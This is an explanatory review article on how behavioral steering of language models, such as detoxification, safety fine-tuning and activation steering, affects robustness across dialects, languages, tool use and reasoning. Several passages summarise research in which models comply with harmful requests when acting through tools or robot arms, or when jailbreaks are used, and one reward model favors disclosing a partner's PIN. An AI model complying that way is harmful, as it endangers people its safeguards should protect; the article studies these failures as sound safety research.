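# Does Behavioral Steering Make Language Models Less Robust Outside the Cases It Was Built For?

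## What is behavioral steering, and what could it make less robust?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Developers usually change a model after its initial training and before releasing it, so that it answers questions, declines dangerous requests, avoids slurs or keeps to a set format. Behavioral steering means any deliberate change of this sort to what a model tends to say or do. Developers steer a model by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen examples), by altering its computation or choice of words while it runs, and by filtering its training data or output.

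Developers build any steering method on a limited set of examples, but people then use the model for almost anything. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) described a tension between controlling a language model and keeping it robust, and later studies disagree about how general that tension is. The question is whether a steered model does worse on unfamiliar inputs than the same model would without steering. If it does, the cause could be particular methods or steering in general.

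### How a model picks its next word

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a model continues "So long and thanks for" using a vocabulary of four words. The network gives each word a raw score, called a logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Real vocabularies contain tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), but the procedure is the same.

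The scores depend on the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, and on the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes from the weights and the current text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Developers then usually train it to imitate example answers to instructions, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, they train it to favor the better of two answers, usually as judged by people.

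### Five places to intervene

Steering can start with the training data. Before pretraining, developers remove documents that a classifier scores as toxic or that would help someone build a weapon. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, groups this filtering with "unlearning", which removes specific knowledge from a model after it has been trained.

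Steering can also change the model's weights. Unlearning does this, as does most fine-tuning, including safety fine-tuning, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests or follow stated values. A variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them.

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, leaving the training data and weights unchanged. In the simplest version, a researcher runs the model on texts that show some behavior and on texts that lack it, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a steering vector *v*. To steer the model, the researcher replaces the activations *h* at some layer with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.

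Decoding-time control acts on the next-word probabilities. Suppose a developer wants to make "all" less likely in the example above and subtracts 2 from its score. Its probability falls from 0.44 to about 0.10, and the probability of "the" rises from 0.33 to 0.53. Because probabilities must add up to one, lowering one word's probability raises the probability of every other word, including those the developer had no preference about.

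Finally, steering can act on the finished output. A classifier can block an answer, or the system can generate ten answers and return the one the classifier scores as least toxic.

Developers combine these measures. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes safeguards applied during training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one can stop what another misses. The categories also overlap. Adding one fixed vector to a model layer has the same effect as changing a set of constants in the weights, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) tests a single steering objective as a weight update, as LoRA and as an activation vector. Instructions in the prompt also change behavior, but they don't alter the model or the system around it, and researchers mostly use them as a comparison.

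### The steering distribution

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse help with crimes. She collects 300 harmful requests in English, each a sentence or two long, and pairs them with refusals. She adds some harmless requests with ordinary answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. She then fine-tunes the model and keeps the settings that work best on another hundred requests of the same kind. Short English chat requests are her steering distribution, meaning the range of inputs on which developers build, tune and check a steering method. Some research uses sets about this small. For example, Goyal and Daumé (2026) computed steering vectors from 256 training examples in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*.

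Once the model is in use, one person writes to it in Slovenian, another pastes in a program, and a company connects it to email and a payment system and leaves it to work through 100,000 tokens of documents. These inputs are out of distribution, and the difference between them and the developer's 300 requests is a distribution shift. Distributional robustness is how well the model keeps its performance and safeguards across such a shift. Bengio and colleagues expect the problem to grow as models act more autonomously, because people can then deploy them in more varied environments than those where developers built the safeguards.

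### Failed transfer, lost abilities, lost safeguards

Papers on this subject often use "robustness" or "generalization" for three different things. They need different tests.

One form of reduced robustness is failed transfer, in which the behavior developers steered for does not appear on new inputs. The test is the success rate on held-out domains, meaning kinds of input the developers did not use. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, kept seven frontier models fixed and changed only the interface. When a user asked for directions in text, the models refused 73% of harmful requests, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. When the models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused 18% to 25%, depending on how they commanded it.

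Success rates like these need careful interpretation, because a model can fail to refuse for reasons unrelated to refusal training. When Sun and colleagues read the transcripts from a physical robot, the most common pattern was that the model had misidentified the object and so never recognized the hazard. Misidentification cannot explain the whole drop, however. Even when given a list of the objects, models that moved the simulated arm never refused the can-on-burner task, whereas models that only had to describe their plan as a robot refused it in 51 of 70 samples.

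In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) use a stricter count. They gave five open models harmful requests, first in chat and then with software tools available, such as one that changes a student's grade. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. A model's general readiness to refuse cannot raise this share, but the share can be low because the model rarely uses tools. The model with the 10% figure called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

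Steering can also weaken abilities unrelated to the behavior it targets. For example, training a model to be polite may make it worse at algebra. Researchers can detect this by measuring accuracy on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, or by measuring perplexity, which is explained in the next part.

The loss of a related safeguard is harder to notice. A chatbot might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. This is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. A developer steers the model to stop it and confirms that the model still refuses plain requests for bomb-making instructions. But when a user puts the same request in a jailbreak, a text written to get around safeguards, the steered model complies where the original would have refused. The developer can find this only by testing refusals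 under shifted conditions, such as jailbreaks, before and after steering. Goyal and Daumé call the property lost here "robust specificity" and distinguish it from whether the steered effect itself carries over.

The same behavior can be a different kind of failure depending on how it came about. A model might answer a harmful request in Slovenian. If its developer had trained it to refuse such requests in English, the refusal failed to transfer. If the model used to refuse in Slovenian and stopped after training that aimed only to make it less prudish, it lost a safeguard. Failed transfer can leave the model no worse than it was, though users may trust it more than they should, while losing an ability or a safeguard makes the model worse.

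### Perplexity and KL divergence

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text that already exists. For a text of *n* tokens, multiply the probabilities that the model gave to each actual token, and raise the product to the power −1/*n*:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If steering cuts the last token's probability to 0.001, the product becomes 1/8,000 and the perplexity rises to 20. Suppressing one token has multiplied perplexity by five, so perplexity is sensitive to steering that discourages particular words.

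Perplexity has limits as a measure. It depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing only models that split it the same way, as a model and its steered version normally do. Filtering finished outputs doesn't change perplexity, because it doesn't change the model's probabilities. A rise in perplexity can also be the goal, as when developers want a model to become worse at predicting insults.

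KL divergence compares two probability distributions directly, with no text to predict and no right answers. For a steered model S and the original O, it sums over all possible next words:

KL(S‖O) = Σ S(word) × ln[S(word) / O(word)]

Suppose the original model starts its reply to a request with "Sure" or "Sorry", each with probability 0.5, and the steered model starts with "Sorry" with probability 0.9 and "Sure" with probability 0.1. Then the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. Two identical models would score 0. The divergence depends on the order in which the models are compared. Measured from the original to the steered model, it is about 0.51.

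A large divergence may be what the developer wanted on harmful requests, but on harmless ones it is a warning that the intervention reaches further than intended. Gupta and colleagues ran a KL check on harmless prompts for a direction associated with refusal in each of five models' activations. At the layer they had chosen, the direction passed in only one model. KL divergence measures the size of a change, but not whether the change is for the worse.

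### Why every drop needs an unsteered baseline

All kinds of models do worse on unfamiliar inputs, so measuring how steering affects robustness requires scores from the unsteered model too. Suppose an unsteered model answers 80% of test questions correctly in English and 60% in Korean, and its steered version answers 78% and 50%. The steered model drops 28 points between the two languages, but the unsteered model drops 20 points as well. Steering lowered accuracy by 2 points in English and 10 in Korean, and the 8-point difference is the loss of robustness due to steering.

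Whether training seems to have made a model less robust can depend on which model it is compared with. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) took a version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model that lacks its refusal mechanism, trained it to refuse with 2,889 English examples, and tested it in 12 European languages. The share of harmful requests to which it gave harmful answers fell from 81.14% to 0.05% in English and from 73.29% to 19.80% in Slovenian. The refusals carried over only partly to Slovenian, but the model became much safer there, which the final rates alone would not show. Meta's own instruction-tuned release gave harmful answers to 7.43% of the Slovenian requests, so using that release as the baseline would suggest a decline in safety. The right baseline for the effect of the English training is the model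 from which that training started.

Results on long inputs need the same caution. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that models working as agents perform much worse by the time inputs reach about 100,000 tokens, even if they accept more than a million, and that their refusal rates shift unpredictably. Some refusal rates rose as the researchers padded the input, and they suspect that something other than safety training caused the increase.

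Steering sometimes does more damage in cases it was not built for, even after accounting for how the unsteered model performs there. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, steered models toward chosen concepts using English data, then tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, comparing each with the unsteered model in the same language. On the smaller of their two models, the concept mostly still appeared. But steering damaged the relevance of the answers more outside English for 11 of 13 methods, and their fluency more for 9 of 13. Plain prompting was among the 11, so the extra damage to relevance does not come only from changing a model's internals.

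In practice, an unsteered version of the same model often does not exist, or a company keeps it private. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, note that scores from a safety-trained model alone are not enough to distinguish an existing weakness in some language from the effect of safety training. They compared four open models with copies stripped of refusal, and found that safety training reduced helpfulness more in most of the other languages they tested than in English. Such a copy only approximates the unsteered model, because removing refusal from a finished model does not restore the model as it was before safety training. Outsiders lack even this approximation for the commercial models that Sun and colleagues used to control a robot. The fall from 73% is good evidence that refusal failed to transfer, but the experiment does not show whether safety training made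 those models any more dangerous with a robot arm than they would have been without it.

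## Why did detoxified models get worse at some dialects and topics?

In 2021, Xu and colleagues tested four ways to detoxify the medium-sized version of GPT-2, that is, to make it less likely to produce insults, slurs, threats and the like. OpenAI had published the model's weights, so the researchers could compare each steered version with the original, a comparison outsiders often can't make today. All four methods reduced toxicity to some degree, but they also made the model worse at harmless text, especially African-American English and text that mentions minority groups.

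African-American English is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) gives two examples of its rules. Speakers can leave out a form of "to be", as in "she fun", and they use an unchanging "be" for habits, as in "he be walking to school". These sentences are grammatical in the dialect, so a model that predicts them badly is failing at ordinary language.

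### Four ways to detoxify GPT-2

All four methods used toxicity labels from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments labeled by human annotators. Xu and colleagues left out comments that 10% to 50% of annotators had called toxic, because the annotators disagreed too much about them.

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) is a form of fine-tuning. The researchers continued training GPT-2 on the nontoxic comments, hoping it would forget toxic language.

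Plug and play language models (PPLM) change GPT-2's activations but not its weights. First, a small classifier is trained to estimate toxicity from the activations. Before picking each word, the program computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the activations would lower the estimated toxicity fastest, and moves the activations a few steps that way. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the change is computed anew for each word.

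GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", directly adjusts GPT-2's next-word probabilities. A second, smaller language model, fine-tuned on the labeled comments, scores the candidate words, and GeDi combines these scores with GPT-2's probabilities. A setting called ω (omega) controls how much weight the scores get.

The fourth method filters finished outputs. GPT-2 writes ten continuations, and the program returns the one that PPLM's classifier scores as least toxic.

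### What the steered models lost

Xu and colleagues measured the damage using tweets in African-American English that an earlier study had paired with versions rewritten in White-aligned English, their term for wording typical of white American speakers. The two versions in each pair have roughly the same content but differ in dialect. The researchers also used a separate set of 1,000 nontoxic tweets containing identity words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

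Perplexity rose sharply on toxic tweets, as the researchers intended, but it also rose on nontoxic ones. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on nontoxic White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on nontoxic tweets with minority identity words.

The most striking result came from increasing GeDi's strength. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. Under strong detoxification, the ratio reached almost 400, so steering increased it about 130-fold. This does not mean that the model's writing was hundreds of times worse, because perplexity rises sharply when a method nearly forbids certain words. At GeDi's default strength of 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, and the researchers had to use 0.3 for their main comparison of methods.

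Human ratings are a better guide to writing quality. The researchers gave each model the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had it continue each one for 30 tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. They found the detoxified models less toxic, though filtering helped little when the prompt was toxic, because GPT-2 seldom wrote even one clean continuation to choose from. More than 80% found GeDi's text less relevant to the topic than the original model's, and the crowdworkers rated every method except DAPT as less fluent.

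Ratings were even lower after prompts in African-American English, especially for staying on topic. Raters preferred GeDi's text on topicality only half as often as they did after White-aligned prompts. Filtering was also rated worse in that dialect, a loss that the automatic measure, perplexity, could not show because filtering cannot change it. However, the sample was small, and crowdworkers who do not speak the dialect may judge its style poorly.

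Xu and colleagues also warn that part of the loss probably comes from a change of medium, since the methods learned from comments and the tests used tweets. This explains the rise on White-aligned tweets better than the gap between dialects, because both halves of each pair are tweets. It could still explain some of the gap if online comments contain little African-American English, because fine-tuning on any comments, toxic or not, would then pull a model away from the dialect. The study did not include a comparison model fine-tuned on a random sample of comments, which would have shown how large this effect was.

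### Labels that confuse dialect with toxicity

Xu and colleagues trace the gap to the toxicity labels. In the datasets of the time, annotators had marked text in African-American English and text with identity words as toxic disproportionately often. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that has nothing to do with what makes a text toxic.

The problem has two sources. Annotators misjudge dialects they don't know. Many toxic comments also attack minorities, so a word like "Muslim" appears in them unusually often, and a classifier can reduce its errors on the training data by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

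*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, collects evidence of bias against African-American English. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African-American English. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators called fewer of these tweets offensive, so at least part of the error came from the annotators. That same year, Thomas Davidson and colleagues found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. In a 2022 study by Sap's group, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African-American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

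Each detoxification method passes this error on. DAPT fine-tunes on comments filtered by the labels, which removes too much of the dialect and too many identity words, so the model loses its ability to model those along with the insults. The other three methods use a classifier or second model that treats the dialect as a sign of toxicity. As a commercial example of what this can look like to a user, Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

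"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" attributes the decline to biased toxicity labels in the training data, but did not test this directly by repeating the experiments with corrected labels. Its evidence is that such labels are known to be biased, and that four quite different methods failed in the same direction when they learned from the same data. If this explanation is right, other kinds of control that learn from biased data should have the same problem. The paper predicts this for methods that steer sentiment, because sentiment datasets are also often biased against certain racial groups.

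### Why stronger steering widens the gap

A made-up example shows how a modest error in a classifier can grow into a very large gap. Methods like GeDi choose the next word *x* roughly according to this rule:

steered probability of *x* ∝ p(*x*) × p(nontoxic | *x*)^w

Here p(*x*) is the original model's probability of *x*, p(nontoxic | *x*) is the classifier's estimate that the text is harmless if it continues with *x*, and *w* is the strength. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the program rescales the results so that they add up to one.

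Suppose a sentence has two equally harmless continuations, one in standard English and one in dialect, and the original model finds them equally likely. The classifier scores the standard wording at 0.9 and the dialect wording at 0.6. Steering then makes the standard wording (0.9/0.6)^w, or 1.5^w, times as likely as the dialect wording. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the penalty for a toxic wording that the classifier scores at 0.1.

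| Strength *w* | Penalty on dialect wording | Chance of dialect wording, if only these two compete | Penalty on toxic wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 40% | 9 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12% | about 59,000 |
| 10 | 58 | 1.7% | about 3.5 billion |

By *w* = 5, the toxic wording has practically disappeared. Doubling *w* to 10 makes the model almost no safer but multiplies the penalty on the dialect by another 7.6. If every token of a text carried the same penalty, a threefold gap in perplexity between the dialects would grow to about 390-fold at *w* = 12.

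If a classifier gave both harmless wordings 0.9, the rule would create no gap between them at any strength. The rule treats all dialects the same, so the damage comes from raising the classifier's error to a power.

### Filtering the training data instead

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found a similar pattern at DeepMind with a larger model and a different main method. They scored the documents in C4, a large collection of web text, with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. They then removed every document that scored above a threshold and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. The baseline was a model trained on the whole collection for the same number of steps.

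In the earlier study, the model may have gotten worse because steering moved it from web text to comments. This design involved no such move, so a change of medium cannot explain the harm here.

Welbl and colleagues report loss, the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens of a text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic, increasing perplexity by about 19%. On those most likely to be toxic, loss rose by 0.9, making perplexity about two and a half times as high. Overall, the strictly filtered model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

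Filtering hurt the model more on tweets in African-American English than on White-aligned tweets, even after the researchers subtracted each group's baseline loss. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on the African-American English tweets (5.53 versus 4.77), probably because only 0.07% of the documents in C4 are in that dialect.

The same happened with topics, which shows that filtering can create a weakness where the original model had none. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model did almost equally well for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but after filtering it did worse for women. The unfiltered model also predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than sentences about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), but filtering hurt performance on sentences about Hispanic Americans more than on those about any other ethnic group.

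Measures of average quality did not reveal these losses. On ordinary web prompts, human raters saw differences of at most 4% in the grammar, comprehensibility and consistency of the filtered models' text. Detoxification also worked on African-American English. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters scored the toxicity of continuations of prompts in that dialect at 0.11 for the unfiltered model and 0.02 for the most strictly filtered one. For White-aligned prompts, the scores were 0.10 and 0.04. With 100 samples per setting, the difference between the dialects is within the noise. In the previous section's terms, the decline is therefore a lost ability rather than a failed transfer.

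Lowering the toxicity scores further would have had little benefit. After strong detoxification, most of the outputs that Perspective still scored as very toxic were harmless according to human raters. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept optimizing that score would be suppressing a lot of harmless text about gay people.

Welbl and colleagues also proved that loss can miss severe bias. Suppose a filter on finished outputs lets every possible text through with a probability of at least ε. The filtered system then produces any given text with at least ε times its original probability, so the text's total loss rises by at most −ln ε, or −(ln ε)/*n* per token for a text of *n* tokens. A filter could reject each text that mentions women 99% of the time, and the loss on a 100-token text about a woman would rise by no more than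 0.046 per token. A small gap in loss is therefore weak evidence of fairness, even though a large gap is good evidence of bias.

They did not think the trade-off was "necessarily unavoidable", and hoped that less biased classifiers would help. Progress on those classifiers has been uneven. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) still lists pretraining filters among the places where African-American English is lost. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested LlamaGuard 3, Meta's classifier for unsafe text, on examples of three slurs. Annotators had labeled each use as derogatory or reclaimed, meaning that members of the targeted group use the word for themselves. LlamaGuard 3 assigned largely the same hazard categories to both kinds of use, with hate by far the most common, and it flagged reclaimed uses of two of the slurs at high rates.

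Models can learn false cues from refusal training in much the same way. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained on harmful requests paired with refusals also learns to refuse in response to harmless phrases that those requests happen to contain.

### Does preference training repeat the pattern?

Much of a chat model's behavior comes from supervised fine-tuning and the preference training that follows it, and neither stage needs a toxicity classifier. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) looked for similar side effects from these stages by comparing nine models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families at successive stages of training.

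The dialect test used transcripts of a guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English. One player gives hints while the other tries to guess a secret word, and the model has to name the word from the transcript. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model named the word correctly about 5% of the time and the Mistral model about 8%, and accuracy differed by roughly one percentage point between dialects. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy Mistral gained from supervised fine-tuning on two datasets.

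| Fine-tuned model | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +29.3 | +20.3 | +15.2 |
| OpenChat | +36.3 | +27.9 | +20.3 |

The gap between dialects grew to as much as 17.1 points, mostly while the models were learning to imitate example answers. Later preference training changed far less, although in one model it gave American English a further significant gain.

Unlike in Xu and colleagues' study, performance improved for every dialect here. Fine-tuning helped speakers of Indian English, but less than it helped Americans. It is also hard to say how equally the original models served different dialects, because they failed more than nine games in ten, which left little room for differences. The result is good evidence that the benefits of fine-tuning spread unevenly, but it does not show that fine-tuning made the models less robust.

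The results for other languages were more encouraging, even though the developers had aimed mainly at English. On multiple-choice reading questions in nine languages, most scores rose significantly and none fell significantly. On a second task, extracting an answer from a passage, two of the four finished chat models, Tülu and Starling, improved in most languages. A third, Zephyr, got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four scored lower in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

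Ryan and colleagues found a likely reason in the fine-tuning data. About 13% of Tülu's examples were in languages other than English, apparently by accident, whereas Zephyr's data was 99.9% English. Tülu's data included just 71 examples in Bengali, and Zephyr's had none. Because they studied finished models, they could not vary the data to confirm this explanation, but it fits the idea that side effects depend on what the steering data covers.

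They also found a bias in a reward model that did not spread to the chat model trained with it. A reward model is a network that scores answers during preference training, in place of a human judge. The one used for Starling ranked countries much as Americans do in Gallup polls, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.93 in two different years. The chat model kept roughly the same rankings as its base model. The researchers suspect that questions about countries rarely came up in training, so the reward model had few chances to influence those rankings. A classifier used at decoding time doesn't have this limit, because it acts on every word the model writes.

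### Detoxification in other languages

Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) later studied detoxification beyond English in *Breaking mBad!*, testing 392 combinations of models, training methods and languages. In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned Aya Expanse, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, on 300 neutral sentences in a single language and then had it complete toxic sentences in seven languages. Its average toxicity score before fine-tuning was 23.05 out of 100. Training in Spanish lowered the score by 10.41 points and training in German by 9.31, but training in Chinese raised it by 8.21 and training in Hindi by 9.57.

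Beniwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarity of script and to how much of each language was in the pretraining data. Script cannot fully explain it, because training on Hindi raised toxicity in Hindi too, by 12.69 points. All the scores come from Perspective API, which may be less accurate in some languages than in others.

*On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) examines a narrower technique that alters selected weights to change how a model responds to toxic requests. Edits made with English data mostly failed to protect the models when the same attacks came in another language. The main exception was one combination of model and editing method. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports more generally that detoxification in English carries over unreliably to other languages, and that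 current techniques can suppress legitimate dialect and identity-related expression.

### Dialect gaps in current models

Recent models still do worse on African-American English, though by far less than a factor of 400. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave eight models about 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning, each written in both standard and African-American English. Every model scored 1.5 to 5.7 points lower on the dialect version. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 91.1% on the standard version and 88.0% on the dialect version. In a related test on smaller open models, the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while random typing errors lowered it by at most 1.23.

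Much of this gap seems to have existed before any steering. Nine base models, which had only been pretrained, all predicted the dialect versions less well, with an average loss 0.56 higher. Yang does not report the base models' accuracy separately for each dialect, so it is unclear from the study whether later training widened or narrowed the gap.

Reward models are a plausible cause, since they could penalize a dialect much as toxicity classifiers do. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. When software translated the pairs into African-American English, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. In standard English the reward model favored the refusal,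 but in the translated version it favored an answer that supplied a PIN.

All 17 reward models also scored standard English higher than the translations. But when Mire and colleagues used tweets by real speakers, paired with standard versions written by people, six reward models favored standard English and nine favored the dialect. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from stilted machine translation, although tweets are also unlike the text that reward models normally score. Yang also found small effects across ten reward models, and the preferred dialect changed with the type of problem. Reward models seem to affect dialect inconsistently, whereas toxicity labels steadily penalized it.

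Tests of understanding may also miss the effects of preference training. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained three open models on regional varieties of English and measured them after each stage. Further pretraining and supervised fine-tuning largely determined the scores on dialect benchmarks. Preference training barely changed the scores, but it visibly changed the English the models wrote. Human judges found the output more dialectal after training that targeted Australian, Indian or Northern British English than after broad training.

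*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six instruction-tuned models favor standard English when continuing text in the dialect. It used 17,479 tweets in African-American English and translations of them into standard English by Google's Gemini. Even after an opening in the dialect, all six models gave lower perplexity to the standard continuation. That may overstate the bias, because Gemini wrote the standard versions and language models tend to find each other's text easy to predict. The results were more mixed when the models had to choose between two continuations. After a dialect opening, Microsoft's Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time, whereas Google's Gemma 3 chose the dialect 63.4% of the time.

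The same researchers then used steering to reduce the bias. They used 7,000 pairs of tweets to compute a steering vector from standard English toward the dialect. Adding the vector made the models choose the matching dialect 18 to 24 points more often. Perplexity on standard English rose by less than 5% in five models and by 19.4% in the sixth, and accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics changed by at most 2.5 points. Each pair had the same meaning in different dialects, so the vector could not inherit errors from toxicity labels. However, the test tweets came from the same collection as those used to compute the vector, so it is unclear how the steered models would handle the dialect in speech or formal writing.

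## What does safety fine-tuning cost a model on other tasks?

Detoxification did the most damage to models' handling of text that classifiers mistook for toxic. Safety fine-tuning can also weaken abilities unrelated to harm, such as translation and mathematics. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or the safety tax in work on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. The loss varies widely. In one experiment, training on a thousand refusals halved a reasoning model's accuracy, while in another, safety training caused no measurable loss. Much of the difference comes from the training data and method. Fine-tuning on subjects unrelated to safety can do just as much damage.

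### The tax during preference training

*SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the safety tax as J(θ₀) − J(θ), where J(θ₀) is a model's reasoning score before safety training and J(θ) is its score afterward. If the score did not fall, the tax is zero. The size of the tax therefore depends on the baseline.

Amanda Askell and colleagues described the alignment tax in 2021. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tracked it over the course of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference training that makes answers more likely if a reward model scores them highly. The researchers started with OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model they had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those picks.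 The preference data favored helpful and harmless answers.

As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a developer who tested only common sense early in training would have seen an improvement. Because the training rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness together, the experiment cannot show how much of the declines came from rewarding harmlessness.

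Lin and colleagues also tried to reduce the tax with early stopping, penalties on weight changes, LoRA and several other methods. All of them helped, but all also lowered the reward. One of the simplest methods gave the best trade-off. It averages the weights from before RLHF (θ₀) and after it (θ) as (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ, with α between 0 and 1. Mixing in pretraining data did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much pretraining data as RLHF data, probably because the sample covered only about 0.01% of the full pretraining data.

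### A thousand refusals

Safety fine-tuning can reduce accuracy more in reasoning models than in other models, because their accuracy depends on long chains of thought. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by fine-tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on worked examples of reasoning. That training had greatly improved the model's mathematics, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%.

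Huang and colleagues then tried to restore safety through SFT on 1,000 examples, repeated five times. They built one dataset, DirectRefusal, which pairs harmful questions with a fixed, short thought and an immediate refusal. The other, SafeChain, by Fengqing Jiang and colleagues, contains long chains of thought about whether and how to answer. The table gives percentages. AIME and MATH-500 consist of math problems, and GPQA of graduate-level science questions.

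| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than before it had any reasoning training. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. Some of these differences are based on few questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there is three problems. DirectRefusal's safety result is also somewhat inflated, because its training and test questions both come from the BeaverTails collection. The result shows how well the model refuses questions similar to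 those it was trained on.

Results differed for two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by 8 points and did not reduce harmful answers (29.5% before, 30.5% after). On a model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by only 1 point, but harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

Jiang and colleagues had reported that training on SafeChain made models safer and improved their results on some reasoning benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues found losses on every benchmark they tried. The amount and kind of data may explain part of the difference, since Huang and colleagues used only 1,000 plain harmful requests from a dataset of about 40,000 examples. How closely the data matched the model may explain more. A DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's chains of thought, and the model that lost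 only 1 point had also learned from DeepSeek. Huang and colleagues suspected that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write without it.

The study has no comparison model trained for just as long on a thousand harmless questions with equally short reasoning, so the loss could come from learning to refuse or from learning to reason briefly.

### Safety data in the model's own words

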